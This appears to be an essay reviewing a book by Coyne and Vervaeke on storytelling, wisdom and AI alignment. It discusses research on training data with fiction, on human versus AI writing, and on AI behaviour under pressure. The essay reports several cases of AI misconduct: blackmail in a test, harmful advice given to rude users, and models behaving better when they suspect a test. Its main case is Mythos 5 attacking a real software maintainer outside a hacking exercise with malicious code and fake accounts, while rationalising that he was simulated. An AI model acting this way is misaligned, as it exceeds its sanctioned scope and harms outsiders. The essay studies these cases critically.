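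For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four fairly small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. These documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown.

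| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones. They also had a larger effect than removing the discussion of AI, perhaps because many of them showed an AI considering the harmful option and then rejecting it. Coyne would recognise that as a crisis followed by a climax. The advantage lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

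After that later training, however, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one, so gloomy stories don't always make models behave worse. The models were also much less capable than the leading ones, and choosing between two answers is very different from acting in the world.

Kutasov and colleagues worked with much stronger models and tested fiction more directly. They suspected that Claude mistook the blackmail test for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more in a related sabotage test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. They therefore generated stories about AIs that behave admirably, including about 12,000 that narrate the character's thoughts as it sets boundaries or stays calm in a hard conversation. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Stories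 of this kind and documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

The characters may not need to be AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave such advice in 16% of its conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

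In further tests on another model, Kimi-K2.6, the researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different verbal quirks. The model picked up the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. The helpful character, a courteous adviser, resembles a mentor, so a model might learn worse habits from a mentor with a hidden grudge than from an obvious villain. However, real training data contains much besides stories, and the effect was sometimes much weaker when the researchers mixed in other text.

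None of this gives much support to Coyne's account of structure. The stories in *Story Imprinting* were only 500 to 1,000 words long and had no clear plot and no turning point or arc, yet the model still picked up the characters' traits. In one set, the helper gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator hinted that they disliked the work by describing body language such as pauses at the keyboard. After training on these stories, the model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories.

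## What an aligned machine and a wiser humanity would be

A language model can learn good habits from stories and still, in Vervaeke's view, care about nothing. His account of an aligned machine starts with the paramecium, a single-celled organism without language.

In the Keating interview on Petersonsphere, Vervaeke compares a paramecium with a fire. Both organise themselves, but the paramecium also seeks the conditions it needs to survive, moving toward food and away from poison. He calls such a system autopoietic, or self-making. It has real needs, so some things are good for it and others bad. He thinks all caring starts with such needs, and that people have since put the ability to care to new uses, much as they use the tongue for speech although it didn't evolve for that. They now care about what is true, good and beautiful as well as about food and danger. He argues that only a being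 that cares in this way can answer to norms. A machine without such care would have only its programming, which he doesn't trust to hold.

The argument is weakest where it moves from needs to values. A creature's needs give it an interest in itself, and a machine that had to keep itself going would have a new reason to resist being shut down. Vervaeke accepts that most living things never come to care about truth and goodness. He says that intelligence alone, even at the level of a cat or dog, is probably not enough to give a creature a self. Yet dogs are devoted to their owners, and many people would be happy with a machine like that. People bred much of this devotion into dogs over thousands of years, so care can be real even when outsiders have shaped it.

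Coyne agrees that a machine would need a body. He adds that it would need an umwelt, the world as it appears to a particular kind of creature, and that sensing should come first, followed by feeling, thinking and acting. Language models started partway through this order. They learned from text that people wrote after sensing and feeling things, and companies then gave them tools to act with. Coyne doesn't argue for his order in detail, but he thinks a machine would need all four to create something new. His example of novelty is his own speech, since nobody has ever said the same things in quite the same way. Chatbots constantly produce novelty by that standard, so he must mean something more demanding, and storytelling is his best example of it.

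### Can a machine without cares tell a good story?

Coyne told Keating that ChatGPT was poor at the metaphors that hold a story together. He said it "doesn't care about the larger questions" that stories try to answer. He expected machines to tell compelling stories only once they could reason, care and form intentions of their own, which he thought was a long way off. Vervaeke added that Tolkien built a world and Austen built selves, and that these machines have neither. If they are right, a compelling story from a machine would suggest that it had become an agent.

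Researchers have since compared human and AI writing many times, and the results depend heavily on who is judging. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) summarises earlier work in which ordinary readers often preferred AI texts, in one case to Shakespeare, while literary experts favoured professional writers.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested both groups. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from a prompt with examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage, without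 knowing which was which, and chose one. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people.

The table gives the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage over the human one. Figures above 1 favour the AI.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
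| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |

With prompted models, the experts agreed with Coyne by a wide margin. Fine-tuning reversed their judgment without giving the model a body or needs. It removed much of the cliché the experts had disliked, at a median cost of $81 per author, including generating the text.

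Coyne could point out that experts judged the fine-tuned model much better at sounding like the author than at writing well, and that the authors it copied did care about something. Some of that care may come through second-hand, as a recording of a violinist can move people although the loudspeaker feels nothing. A 450-word passage also can't test how a whole book is organised, which Coyne told Keating a writer would still have to work out alone. But the experiment used models that are now old, so it probably understates what AI can do.

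*StoryScope* (2026) compares narrative choices in human and AI fiction, and its results don't quite match Coyne's complaint that AI stories stay on the surface. AI narrators explained the story's theme 77% of the time, compared with 52% for human narrators, so if anything they spelled out the meaning too often. The AI plots also had tighter chains of cause and effect, fewer loose ends and more endings that the protagonist brings about. These traits are rather close to what Story Grid teaches, and an editor using only the Five Commandments might well rate the messier human stories lower.

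The AI stories also often conveyed emotion through physical sensations. Where a human author might just write that a character felt afraid, the AI described a tightening chest and a cold sweat. The AI has no body, so vivid descriptions of physical feeling are poor evidence that a story's author has one.

Readers may not mind whether anyone cared. For *Know Your Author* (2026), researchers labelled short stories as the work of a human or an AI, or gave no label. Stories labelled as human work received an average rating of 4.72, those labelled as AI work 4.52, and those without a label 4.37. Differences that small could easily be chance. The study found no sign of a strong preference, though it might have missed a slight one.

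A closely related paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports interviews with 21 writers who had learned that they preferred AI passages to human ones. The writers minded a great deal, and many no longer trusted their own taste. Some came to see the purpose of writing as lying more in the process and the intention behind it than in the quality of the result.

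Coyne could reasonably take the same position, but he would then have to give up his test, because if care lies in the process, nobody can detect it by reading the product. A good fraudster can write a moving letter without caring about the recipient, and a loving parent can write a bad poem. Good fiction is evidence of skill, which a machine can learn from the record of what other people cared about.

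### What the model said and what it did

In Story Grid's own theory, readers judge characters by what they choose under pressure, which suggests a better test. Researchers can put a machine under pressure too, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so by accident.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the institute's July 2026 test of the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it targeted a real person outside the exercise who maintained a software project. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of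 the 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking by Anthropic's public models were off.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode with simulated tools so nobody could get hurt. During a long task, the model works from a summary of its progress. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or stopped to ask it about the maintainer.

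After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but with all 16 it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on how the question is worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

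Vervaeke could fairly take this as support, since Mythos 5 had the right sentence about harm available and the sentence did not affect what it did. He makes a similar point about people when he says that merely knowing you should stop smoking is largely useless. But smokers have bodies, needs, and often a strong wish to stay alive, so a gap between what someone says and what they do can't show that a body is the missing part.

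The model's arguments also looked like self-deception, which Vervaeke thinks comes with intelligence. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be a bot from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets the model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning. They say their evidence for this is indirect.

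The same episode is awkward for Vervaeke in another way. He says an agent, unlike a thermostat, can detect the consequences of its behaviour and change that behaviour to get different ones, which Mythos 5 seems able to do. In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, and seldom about harm.

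He might answer that nothing was at stake for the model, which was only pursuing a goal somebody else had set. That may be true, but it would have been little comfort to the maintainer. Machines seem to have gained the power to act in the world before any capacity to care, so anyone who waits until they have bodies to worry about them as agents will start too late.

The study also doesn't favour care over rules as clearly as Vervaeke might like. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, the attack continued in only 3 of 25 runs, a result that 16 facts about the victim had not achieved. The three failures are roughly what Vervaeke would predict of a rule imposed from outside. For now, rules look more dependable than care, but still not dependable enough.

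Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, didn't continue the attack in any run. Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from behaving well when a model suspects a test.

These results suggest a more modest standard than Vervaeke's. An aligned machine would have to change what it does when it judges something harmful, even if nobody asked for that judgement and the task suffers. Researchers can check this without first deciding whether the machine has a self. Mythos 5 fell well short of this standard, even though the standard leaves out most of what Vervaeke means by caring.

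### The wisdom famine

People have a similar problem. Vervaeke says that the culture suffers from a "wisdom famine", and he distinguishes wisdom from knowledge. Wise people see through illusion and self-deception, and they pick out what matters in new, complicated and poorly defined situations.

People can't stop deceiving themselves just by deciding to, and a single remedy tends to fail because the mind adapts to get around it. Cultures therefore developed what Vervaeke calls ecologies of practices, groups of exercises that correct and limit one another. He now recommends mindfulness, dialogue and work with the imagination. Religions used to provide such practices, but many people can no longer believe in them. Vervaeke says he isn't trying to bring the religions back.

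His evidence for the famine comes partly from an exercise with his students. When he asks where they go for information, they pick up their phones. For knowledge they suggest, with less confidence, science or the university. When he asks where they go for wisdom, they fall anxiously silent. The exercise is good teaching but weak evidence of a decline, because we have no answers from students in 1700 to compare. People in religious ages were often foolish too, so he can claim at most that they had somewhere to look for wisdom. He made a stronger practical point when he warned that convincing fake video, combined with language models, would reach people who had never developed the habits of mind to cope with it.

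Becoming wiser is also harder to plan than learning a subject. Vervaeke borrows the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea that people can't reason their way through a transformative experience, because they will come out of it with different commitments and values. Coyne's theory could help here, because a reader can follow a character through a transformation arc before facing anything similar. But if Paul is right, following someone through a change is very different from undergoing it.

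Coyne gave his most practical advice on this when Keating confessed that he no longer read books to his children at night. Keating now asked an AI tool for stories that put the children in a magical unicorn forest, and he found the results repetitive. Coyne told him not to feel guilty, and still treated him as the storyteller. He said the parts that bored Keating were probably where he needed to innovate. Keating could ask what it would have been like to be the princess, instead of asking what happens next and having the unicorn break her leg. Coyne thinks that getting past a cliché takes some reflection on one's own life. On that view, writing a story can work as one of Vervaeke's practices even if the story is never any good.

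### AI as a writing teacher

Coyne hopes that AI will help people do this. He told Keating that learning to write is like learning to swim, because no amount of instruction replaces getting into the pool. With the right software, AI could respond quickly to each attempt, so students would improve before they spoke to a teacher. He also dreams of a time when "a new Hobbit comes out" every week, or perhaps every day, because AI helpers will push writers past the tropes and clichés that first come to mind.

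The feedback is the more realistic hope, because the student cares about the story and the machine doesn't have to. But Coyne says useful feedback needs some picture of what good work looks like, and a machine's picture may be narrow. *StoryScope* found less variety in AI fiction than in human fiction, so an AI teacher with the same tendencies could train students to tidy their plots and explain their themes. If its feedback were quick and slightly wrong, it would spread those habits faster than a human teacher could.

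The daily *Hobbit* conflicts with Coyne's own account of how people grow. He complains that readers think Tolkien wrote the book in a week, when it took years and many false starts. If that struggle does the writer good, a helper that removes it also removes much of the benefit. A helper that asked what the princess felt would be more useful to the writer than one that wrote the scene, though the one that wrote the scene would probably sell better. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviews with writers are also a warning. The writers were highly trained, but finding out how good the machine was left many of them less able to trust the judgement that Coyne wants writers to develop.

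### The commons and the companies

Coyne and Vervaeke want people to pursue wisdom together as well as in private, and they want a fellowship of ordinary people to take responsibility for AI through the commons. They pledged a quarter of the book's proceeds to Vervaeke's foundation, partly to support this. Coyne's examples of the commons are people keeping an eye on the children playing next door and helping one another after a snowstorm. He accepts that the state has to make sure everyone is playing the same game, and that markets let people trade fairly. But he complains that the state and the market have merged over the past 70 years or so, and that people have lost sight of the shared life underneath them.

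The obvious objection is that companies, not neighbours, train frontier models and control what outsiders can learn about them. AISI had access to the models' full reasoning and worked closely with Anthropic, yet Järviniemi and colleagues say they lacked the information about training needed to explain Mythos 5's behaviour confidently. If a government institute with that much access can't learn enough about how a model was trained, well-meaning neighbours have little chance. Villages that share a pasture usually protect it by watching who grazes what and punishing cheats, but the public can't do either with a training run.

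Good manners can even be a weakness. The maintainer's profile invited contributions, as many programmers' profiles do, much the sort of welcome Coyne recommends. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that such an open invitation must be part of the exercise.

The commons still has some influence. Companies need customers and staff, governments need votes, and much of the text that models learn from comes from people talking to one another. But the clearest evidence about how Mythos 5 behaves came from a government body and a company, the two kinds of institution Coyne says people are foolish to turn to. A better division of labour would use the role he already gives the state. Ordinary people could argue about what they want from these machines, and the state could require companies to show independent researchers how they train their models.
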